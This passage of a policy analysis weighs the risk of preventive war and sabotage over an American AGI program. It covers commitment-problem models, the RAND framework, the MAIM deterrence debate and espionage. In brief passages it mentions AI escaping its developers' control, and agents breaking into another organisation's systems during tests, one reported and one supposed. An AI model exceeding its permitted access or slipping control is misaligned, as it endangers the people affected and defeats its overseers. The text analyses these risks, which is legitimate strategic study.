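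Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the danger of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. To keep the peace, the weaker but rising state has to promise the stronger one at least as much as the stronger one could get by acting immediately. But if the shift is large and fast enough, Powell writes, the rising state is "certain to want to renege". The declining state foresees this and acts while it still can. Both may regret this outcome. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains, the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would be worthless later.

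Learning more about a rival doesn't necessarily make a state less willing to fight. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out. The British became more willing to fight as they grew more confident that no terms they could accept would satisfy him. China might similarly learn more about an American program and conclude that its fears were justified.

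### A model of the choice

How large does the shift have to be? Suppose the two states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as influence in East Asia. The rival, which doesn't have the program, would win a war this year with probability p = 0.5, and the winner would keep the whole stake for good. The rival values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit now, so its discount factor is d = 0.9, and owning the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War also costs the rival an amount c. Fighting now is therefore worth

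p/(1 − d) − c = 5 − c

If the rival waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1, and it gets that only if the other state concedes everything. By next year the program has lowered the rival's chance of winning by D. The other state then needs to concede only what the rival could gain by fighting, or nothing if the rival would gain nothing. So waiting is worth at most

1 + dV, where V is the larger of 0 and (p − D)/(1 − d) − c

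| Cost of war (c) | Drop in the rival's chance of winning (D) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

When war costs 2, attacking becomes the better choice once the rival expects its chance of winning to fall by about eight percentage points within the year. The speed of the drop matters as well as its size, because if the same 40-point drop came in eight yearly steps of 5 points, the other state could always concede enough to make waiting worthwhile. If war costs more than 4, attacking is never the better choice, however large the shift.

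The case with c = 2 and D = 0.4 also shows why a promise fails. Suppose war would cost the state with the program 2 as well, so that each side expects 3 from fighting. That state could promise the rival 0.4 a year forever, which would be worth 4 to the rival and leave 6 for itself. Both would do better than in a war. But next year a war would be worth −1 to the rival, so the state could stop paying without being attacked. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so the promise doesn't prevent the attack.

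Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself allow countries to make binding commitments. That would probably come too late to solve the problem, because the rival needs the guarantee before the other side has AGI.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter an attack indefinitely, but only by paying for it every year. If China's countermeasures against American AI cost 0.3 a year forever, that would be equivalent to a single cost of 3 today. A war that cost 2 and was certain to end the threat would then be cheaper, though such certainty is hard to imagine between nuclear powers.

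### Bringing intent back in

So far the rival fears only a worse bargain. The hostile reading of an American program is that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Let destruction be worth −10 to the rival, whether it follows defeat in war or the finished program's use, and let war cost 6. Fighting now is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) − 6 = −6

Let q be the chance that the program's owner uses it to destroy the rival. Otherwise the rival survives but has lost the stake, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth

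1 + 0.9 × (−10q) = 1 − 9q

Attacking is better than waiting only if q exceeds 7/9, or about 78 percent. A rival with the 46 percent belief from the earlier Bayesian example would wait, even if it were certain that the program would succeed and that any expansionist state would use it for destruction. If it gave the program only a 20 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage, q would fall to about 9 percent.

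These results depend heavily on how the rival thinks a war would go. The table shows how high q has to be before attacking looks better than waiting.

| Rival's chance of winning a war now | War costs 2 | War costs 6 | War costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Never | Never |
| 50% | Above 33% | Above 78% | Never |
| 80% | Always | Above 11% | Above 56% |

If the rival expected a war to do it little damage, the 46 percent belief would be enough for it to attack. If it was also confident of winning, it would attack even a program it considered harmless, because it would expect to lose the stake anyway. Katzke and Futerman argue that the option of a limited attack, using hacking or conventional weapons, could make an attack more likely, because an adversary may think these are less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full American retaliation.

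The chance of destruction also includes accidents, because a superintelligence that escaped American control could destroy China whatever Washington intended. If Chinese planners put the chance of deliberate use at 9 percent and the chance of a fatal loss of control at 10 percent, q would be nearly 20 percent, and assurances about American motives would not lower the risk of an accident. But a loss of control would threaten Americans too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used game theory to study the United States and China and concluded that such shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

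### What the model leaves out

In the model, a victory secures the stake forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory of preventive war doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. A country can rebuild its data centers after an attack, and its promises will be no more reliable than before. If a victory secured the stake for only three years, with c = 2 and D = 0.4, the value of fighting would fall from 3 to about −0.6, and waiting would be better. Attacking would be better than waiting only if a victory secured the stake for at least nine years.

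In the model, the rival also chooses only once, although a real government could wait, learn more and still attack later. Suppose the rival in the second version could find out within a year whether the program was hostile, and then fight on the same terms as today. Waiting would always be better, because even if the program was certain to be hostile, a war next year would leave the rival with 1 + 0.9 × (−6) = −4.4, compared with −6 for a war now. An intelligence explosion could remove this option by making next year's war unwinnable.

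The rival also wouldn't know D. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about another country's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Satellite images can show that a data center has grown, but not whether the balance of power will shift by 5 points next year or by 40. Most governments would probably wait, but a very frightened one might attack early for fear of missing its chance.

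Finally, the model lets only the rival attack. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can promise not to. Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p₂ its chance if it attacks second, and measure each side's cost of war, c₁ and c₂, as a share of the whole stake. No peaceful settlement can enforce itself if

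p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent and war does each side damage worth a tenth of the stake, at least one side will be tempted to attack under any settlement. If the damage is worth a quarter of the stake, some settlements will hold. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of striking first, they didn't reason that war was bound to come however they settled their disputes. Fearon expects first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept.

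In Root's simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" make the situation less stable. But the game assumes that sabotage is always the better choice, so it can't establish whether that is true in practice. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want above all to survive, and conclude that each would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other to hold back.

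### The RAND framework

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND analyzed the political side of the same choice in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They developed a framework of variables and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. The variables correspond roughly to D, p, c and q.

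D corresponds to the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring runaway economic growth and a decisive military edge. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to come fast and whoever reaches AGI first to stay ahead. Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because countries that are behind can still hope to catch up.

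In the model, D would be modest if nuclear deterrence survived AGI and could be enormous if it didn't. A commentary by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, adds that if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever wins the race.

The effectiveness of an attack corresponds to p, which would be high if AGI depended on a few vulnerable sites and low if the work could continue elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. Clark describes this as making attacks more costly, but in the model it would mainly make them less likely to succeed, which also discourages rivals from attacking.

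The third variable, c, is the cost of an attack. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, most of the expected cost comes from the chance of escalation. Chinese leaders who thought they could disable an American data center without starting a general war would estimate a much lower c than those who expected retaliation against Chinese cities.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict seems. It resembles q but also includes the fear that the other state will make excessive demands once it is stronger. American talk of an "eternal 1991" could therefore matter even if nobody in Beijing expected an invasion. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might take the gamble if they expected to be "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction" and believed force could prevent this without a general war.

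According to the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and a preventive attack is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. An earlier version of the paper has the same two findings.

In the model, a country that already has AGI has seen it work and may be able to use it to attack more effectively and at less risk, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a strong opponent because of a forecast. If the United States built AGI first, it might therefore be more tempted to attack a Chinese project than China had been to attack the American one. If Chinese leaders expected the first country with AGI to stop everyone else from building it, waiting would look worse to them.

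For Clark, this research raises an awkward question about what to tell policymakers, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become can prepare for it but may also be more willing to attack. A declared crash program would largely settle the question by showing every government that Washington took the prospect of powerful AI seriously.

Rendall and colleagues say that destroying a rival's AI program might not be feasible, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might accept the risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion.

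War could also begin over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there would turn into war. Powell's theory helps explain why. States find it harder to compromise over things that affect their future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because a concession makes the other side stronger in the next dispute. If Taiwan's chip plants could determine who builds AGI first, both governments would have another reason not to give way.

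### Three conditions for racing without war

Katzke and Futerman give three conditions for racing without a serious risk of war: ignorance among the adversaries, secrecy and a close race. An American program would have trouble meeting any of them for long.

Rivals' ignorance is a poor basis for American policy, since the case for racing already assumes that governments understand what superintelligence could do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy think tank IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and competently. It adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. That doubt might keep Beijing calm for a while, but it could also make the eventual shock worse. A government can adjust if it sees its position weaken by, say,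 5 points a year, but after dismissing the danger for years it may discover a 40-point shift all at once.

Secrecy would not help either, because even the program's progress would be hard to hide. IAPS thinks American projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical development. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says the leading AI companies are far from ready to keep capable state hackers from stealing their systems. Such leaks would alert Beijing to American progress, but they would also give it less reason to bomb the laboratory if it could copy the results.

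Only the third condition, a close race, could describe the present. A rival that expects to catch up, or even win, would normally prefer to spend its money on its own program. But a crash program is meant to make victory nearly certain, and the more convincingly Washington presented it that way, the less reason Beijing would have to believe that it could win. Chinese leaders might also give up that belief only after an intelligence explosion had begun in the United States. They would then have a strong motive to attack and very little time to think.

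### How lasting a lead could be

The evidence from 2026 points to an American lead of months, though nobody can measure it exactly. As the previous section described, some Chinese engineers put themselves months or more behind. Z.AI claimed in August to have matched Anthropic's Mythos, but it had an interest in claiming this, and one company's success with one kind of system doesn't mean China has caught up in general. Still, the American lead doesn't look like a monopoly that would last for years.

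Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run the systems. So stealing a copy would not be enough to make China equal to the United States. If the United States could run a million copies of an AI researcher and China only 100,000, the Americans would do much more research with the same system. Their lead would then depend on chips and electricity, which are harder to steal than software.

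A lead of a few months matters more if AI speeds up technological progress. In the 2023 expert survey mentioned earlier, more than half of participants thought there was at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, consider "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" likely if countries keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier rate.

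A five-year advantage in weapons would frighten any general staff, but if China accelerated in the same way six months after the United States, it would reach each stage only six months later. The threat to China would then depend on how much the United States could do in those six months. If American AI designed a nearly perfect missile defense that took the armed forces three years to build, China would have an equally capable AI for two and a half of those years and could work on countermeasures. But an American AI that found a way into Chinese command networks might be able to use it within days. A short lead is therefore most threatening in cybersecurity and least so where a country has to build many large machines.

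A leader could also try to prolong a short lead by sabotaging its pursuer. Burdette and Demelash consider this the most dangerous case in relative terms. Chinese planners would have to ask how long China would need to catch up and whether Washington would allow it to.

### Whether faster development would be safer

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals' systems can do, how those rivals interpret risk or where they draw their red lines. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks other countries would spend less time guessing if development were faster and they could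 follow its progress.

Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would help, by simulating how a blockade or a sanction would affect a crisis and warning leaders how the other side might interpret it. Governments would need common ways of testing and reporting these forecasts, but they wouldn't need to share their secrets. She concedes that governments might trust the systems too much, and that errors could compound and lead to escalation.

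To illustrate her argument about time, suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 2 percent risk that a miscalculation leads to an attack. The total risk is about 33 percent over 20 years, but only about 10 percent over five. That benefit disappears if haste raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, because the risk over five years is then 34 percent.

Brundage thinks competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that rapid change makes international crises likely. Kreps answers that speed has to come with transparency, so that other governments can observe test results and the scale of training. But she admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival doesn't, and that China might see secrecy as a way to get ahead. A crash program would tempt the United States in similar ways.

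Kreps treats the danger mainly as a problem of information, but even complete transparency would not solve the commitment problem. Two governments that saw each other's progress perfectly could still face a shift in power so large that no promise would be believable. Faster development would compress that shift into fewer years. In the model, the two sides can settle when the drop is 5 points a year, but a drop of 40 points in one year leads to an attack when war costs 2.

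Whether acting early looks better than waiting also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes that it is 15 to 30 years off, which would leave a long period of uncertainty that a crash program could shorten. Brundage, writing in the same volume in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and a crash program would shorten it very little while making the shift in power more sudden.

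## Sabotage, and the attempt to deter by threatening it

A rival that feared an American AGI program would have options between waiting and open war. It could steal from the program, corrupt its software or damage its equipment, and it may be able to deny having done so. Sabotage can be worth doing even if it doesn't end the threat, since a country six months behind needs only about six months of delay to catch up. In the model from the previous section, c, the cost of acting, is much lower for sabotage than for war, but a success doesn't last as long.

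Sabotaging an AI data center might be cheap, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and they spent a year asking more than 100 specialists how a government-backed project could work. They and a group of former special forces operators also toured an AI data center whose building cost about $2 billion. One of the operators thought an attack costing less than $30,000 could destroy a key part of such a site, and the center's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. These are a few people's estimates, and outsiders can't check them because Harris and Harris blacked out the method. They add that cheap fixes would block the simplest versions of the attack.

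### The range of sabotage

Espionage, the mildest step, shows a rival how far the project has come and where it is weak, and may also yield a copy of the model. Covert interference goes further and targets the computers, their power supply, their spare parts or the model itself. An open strike on a data center would be an act of war.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, reviewed the debate in December 2025 and ranked the possible attacks by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons. He thinks China becomes much less likely to act with each step up. He points out that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so, and that either might keep the United States from trusting its own AI with military work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but American engineers might spend months looking for code that wasn't there.

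### What a declaration changes for a saboteur

At present, a saboteur would have to work out which of several companies' data centers mattered most. A crash program would largely remove that difficulty by concentrating the best chips and researchers in a few places and announcing their purpose. Its data centers would also be hard to shelter from missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that the data centers for the most advanced AI are so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground.

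But a national program would be better protected. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and they want the government to build a new data center with security designed in from the start. Attacking a national program would also be more dangerous for the attacker. A president might treat the hacking of a company as a crime, but would find it harder to treat an attack on the country's main security project that way.

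Harris and Harris expect many of these protections to take months or years, and replacing Chinese-made parts in the supply chain would certainly take years. After the announcement, a rival would know what to attack before the protections were in place. A government already considering sabotage would then have a reason to start early.

A Chinese official would find another reason in the same report. Harris and Harris want the American project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries from the start, and to use new AI capabilities for this as they become available. Chinese planners who took this as a guide to American policy would expect the United States to sabotage their laboratories whatever they did.

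### The MAIM argument

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They named the idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

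1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, because it could invent and field new weapons much faster than they could. It might even overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. If that state lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone, including its allies.
3. No promise of peaceful use would satisfy its rivals.
4. The rivals could see such a project coming, and they have the means to disrupt it.
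5. They would rather disrupt it than accept either danger, so they will threaten sabotage and carry it out if they have to.
6. States that foresee this will not race to superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They thought its advocates assumed that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of a runaway system killing everyone, rather than try to prevent either. A diagram in their paper shows how such a project could unfold, with branches for whether China sabotages it and whether the Americans keep control of their AI, among others. Most of the paths end in escalation. In one, the United States outpaces China, suffers no sabotage and keeps control, but doesn't get superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

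Wang's signature is surprising because it came two months after his "AI War" advertisement. The paper recommends competing hard with China and refusing to seek a monopoly. These are compatible in principle, but a reader in Beijing might not see the difference between competing hard and seeking a monopoly.

Hendrycks and his co-authors meant MAIM both to describe how states will behave and to advise them. They recommend that governments tell each other what they would not tolerate, respond to it in small steps, let others see into their projects, and avoid fortifying data centers in ways that look like preparation for a race. Hendrycks and Khoja repeat this advice.

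Much of the argument over MAIM concerns its comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, when peace had depended on neither being able to win by doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they use the nuclear case only as a teaching aid. They consider American action against Iran's nuclear program a closer parallel, and they intend MAIM to last only some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Unlike Iran, however, both the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

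### Whether a rival could see how close a project is

A saboteur has to act after a project becomes dangerous enough to justify the risk and before it is finished. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe this as a race against "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level its rivals tolerate. If China needed three months to notice a breakout and two more to prepare a response, it could stop a project that needed a year but not one that needed four months.

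Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably observing a rival's AI project is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that even when a project is in full view, rivals may not be able to tell how dangerous its AI is. Barnett and Scher worry particularly about small amounts of extra training. A rival can see a huge new data center, but it might have little warning if an existing model needs only a modest improvement to become dangerous.

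David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on inspections to see each other's progress better. They also say, correctly, that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But this doesn't help their case much, because a threat to attack at the right moment won't be reliable if rivals can't see each other's progress.

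Delaney expects China's spies to follow American progress closely. Even if they do, they may not understand what they see, because it is harder to predict the effects of a technology that has never existed than to steal a document about it.

### Where the line would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami. If the United States keeps adding a little computing power and training slightly better models, China may never see a single step worth a crisis.

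Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating it as intolerable for a country to let AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They call this an intelligence recursion, which could start an intelligence explosion, and distinguish it from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. The difference would be hard to detect from outside, because a foreign intelligence agency would have to tell a laboratory where AI did nearly all the research from one where it did all of it. Employees of leading laboratories told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of their laboratory's code in February 2025, and they expected the share to reach three quarters by the end of that year.

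Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a threat needs a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how much damage to the American power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who are more cautious near NATO countries because they might be shot down, although NATO has never said exactly when. These examples show that a country can leave its response uncertain. But everyone would know if the power failed or an aircraft crossed a border. When the activity is inside a laboratory, the two governments might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

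Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to attack would be too vague to work if its trigger were "AGI". This is a problem for a declared AGI program, because the announcement would name a goal but not the point at which rivals should worry. A rival that took the term seriously might start worrying on the day of the announcement.

Mazarr thinks the lack of a line is good news. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country will face a single moment when it has to attack or submit. He objects to a doctrine that tells governments to look for such a moment anyway. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

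### How much time sabotage would buy

The United States could rebuild a damaged data center or move the work to another one. Wildeford and Delaney also expect training to depend less and less on a single place, which would make it harder to stop. Barnett and Scher add that a saboteur may run out of methods, because the victim learns from each attack what to repair.

Suppose each successful attack delays the program by six months. The first attack has an 80 percent chance of success, but better defenses halve the chance each time, to 40 percent, then 20. Even if the attacks never stopped, they would delay the program by only 9.6 months on average. That might be enough for China to catch up if it was six months behind. It would be much less useful to a country with no serious AI program of its own, such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a country might prefer preventive war if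 it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's AI.

They and Delaney also point out that defense takes time. A program that had to protect every cable and check every component would have less money and attention for research. So a threat of sabotage could slow the United States even if China never carried it out.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND researchers, commented on MAIM within days of its publication. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the researchers objected that a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue its program, since it loses the program whether it stops or is sabotaged.

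A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to the United States, the race costs 1 whether it succeeds or not, and giving up is worth 0. If the chance that sabotage stops the program is s, racing is worth

10(1 − s) − 1

The United States would keep racing unless sabotage had a better than 90 percent chance of success, and few acts of sabotage are that reliable. If outside pressure and the cost of defenses raised the downside of racing to 3, a 70 percent chance would be enough to deter it. If stopping also brought an agreement with China worth 2 to the United States, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

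Hendrycks and Khoja make the same two points in words, arguing that rivals can gradually make racing less worthwhile and that the threat can push both sides toward an agreement neither would otherwise accept. They add that even a state that kept racing might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes what MAIM is, because sabotage now mainly makes an agreement more attractive, and peace depends on that agreement.

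Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing when they say that a country would amply confirm its belligerent intentions by fortifying its data centers and refusing to negotiate. A frightened country would also fortify its data centers, particularly if its rival had threatened to sabotage them, and so would a country worried about terrorists. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient because they think it would deter conflict. If Washington followed their advice while Beijing reasoned as Hendrycks and Khoja do, China would read American caution as aggression.

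### Whether the victim would hit back

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could deter sabotage. The first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be more provocative. They describe an alternative in which Washington promises massive retaliation, protects its data centers and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

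Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same fact for the opposite purpose. They cite the possible nuclear response to a cyberattack as a vague threat that has deterred attacks on the power grid. If it protects power stations, it may protect data centers too. China would then be the country that held back, and the American program would continue.

They answer that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a rival sabotages the project without waiting to be attacked. This addresses the objection that China might have lost the ability to strike back by the time it needed to. But it doesn't settle what the United States would do after the sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney also ask.

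Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He reasons that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China could make backing down easier by accepting limits on its own AI. If China sabotaged the American program while racing ahead itself, he would expect the United States to escalate. Backing down would also be politically difficult because a president who gave way after sabotage would look weak, so Delaney suggests that the president slow the program and cite its safety problems as the reason.

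### Whether the threat would be believed

Mazarr thinks neither country could carry out the threat in full without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He and his colleagues also think fear of sabotage would give a country a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, it could use that superintelligence to prevent the attack.

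Mazarr's number applies to an attempt to disable a country's whole AI industry, but Hendrycks and Khoja have a smaller operation in mind. To delay one project, a rival might need only to corrupt its software or interrupt its chip supply. They are probably right that this would be feasible against a program that concentrated its work in a few places. A crash program would make the threat of sabotage against it easier to believe, at least until its defenses were ready.

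American officials might still think China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. A series of small attacks would be more convincing, because it would let China show that it was serious before doing anything that might start a war.

Another obstacle to the threat is that governments, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a state could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war and sabotage as self-defense. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The United States and China would each have a respectable argument that the other had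 started the conflict.

### What Delaney's odds imply

Delaney reduces the MAIM argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it powerless, either because the Communist Party would lose control of the country or because China would stop being a great power. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60 percent chance that sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. He multiplies these to get about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will describe what happens.

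The same figures also give odds for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless | 30% |
| China expects this but doesn't delay American AI by six months or more | 28% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

By these odds, sabotage would lead to restraint three times for every two times that the United States fought on after a serious Chinese attack. The second outcome, at 17 percent, is the most dangerous in the table. The numbers are one analyst's judgment. He gives them for a world in which the United States leads, and does not consider how a declared program would change them. A declaration would probably raise the 70 percent, because it would draw Chinese attention to the danger. It might make the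 United States less likely to back down, because the president would have staked his reputation on the program.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want an international halt to dangerous AI development, compare a world of mutual sabotage with an American national project. They rate the risk of war as high in both, but prefer sabotage in one respect, because slower progress would make losing control of an AI less likely. Sabotage would not solve that problem by itself, however, and governments that no longer feared each other could still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons.

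### The espionage dilemma

The United States would have to decide how well to guard the program's secrets, and either choice could provoke China. If the secrets leaked, China could copy the results, and the American lead would shrink or disappear. If they didn't leak, China couldn't catch up by theft or see how much time it had, so attacking the program's buildings would look more appealing.

Harris and Harris care most about leaks. They write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". They think the government should protect the program against the world's most capable state hackers, which a former Israeli cyber operative told them would be "really hard". But if the government succeeded, it would also shut out spies who might have reported to Beijing that the program was behind schedule or had a limited purpose.

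Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage needs security within a narrow range. Security must be tight enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but still let rival governments see progress and interfere with it. Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should not want the highest level of security, because with weaker security cyberattacks would stay effective and China would have less need for missiles. An administration seems unlikely to ask Congress for billions of dollars for a program that China could still break into.

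Even if weak security let China steal American work, China might still sabotage it. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that they considered the following sequence a very real possibility. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to build its own. China then sabotages the American work in a way it can deny, while its own companies finish building the system. The theft makes sabotage more useful, because a country with a copy can use the other side's delay to take the lead. If a shortage of chips left China well behind even after a theft, it might prefer to keep stealing rather than sabotage, since every attack would risk exposing its access.

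Leaks would do most to calm a rival that wanted only to keep up, but a rival that wanted to win could use them to plan sabotage. The Americans might not learn which kind they faced until the sabotage had caused damage.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

Data centers catch fire, lose power and run short of parts even when no one sabotages them. Training runs fail, and a model may behave strangely because of a flaw its own developers introduced. The operators of a crash program would have to investigate such failures while expecting sabotage and under pressure to explain the delay.

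Suppose the program has 20 serious failures in a year and one of them is sabotage. Investigators recognize sabotage 90 percent of the time, but they also mistake an accident for sabotage 10 percent of the time. On average they will blame sabotage for 2.8 failures, and about two thirds of those will have been accidents. If the United States retaliated every time, it would usually be retaliating for an accident. If half the failures were sabotage, 90 percent of the accusations would be right. Officials who believed that China had penetrated everything would tend to assume this second case.

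China could also hide sabotage among ordinary problems. Harris and Harris expect deliveries of Chinese-made generators, transformers and other parts to slow mysteriously as China diverts them to its own data centers. If China never announced the diversion, American companies would blame high demand or shipping problems. They might be right, because these parts are already scarce and a real shortage would cause the same delays.

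If the Americans mistook sabotage for bad luck, it would delay their program but deter nobody. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on small attacks to warn the other side that it has gone too far. China could explain privately what it had done. That would spare the US president public pressure to retaliate, but China would be admitting the attack to the government with the strongest reason to punish it.

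Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage discourages racing no matter who the saboteur is. Even if so, a government that had lost its most important program would still look for someone to blame. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to commit sabotage, since Russia can't compete in AI by other means. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's way of writing code. Russia could attack an American data center and leave evidence that pointed to China, and the United States might then retaliate against the wrong nuclear power.

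An attack might happen without any government ordering it. If a system in an American AGI program broke into a Chinese data center during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would see an intrusion from the American government's own computers. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it, which would mean admitting that it could not control the system.

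## What states have done when a rival neared a powerful new weapon

No government has yet had to choose between attacking a rival's AGI project and living with the result. Governments have faced that choice over nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Most did not attack, though some came close, and those that did attack almost always chose a target without nuclear weapons.

### The record since 1941

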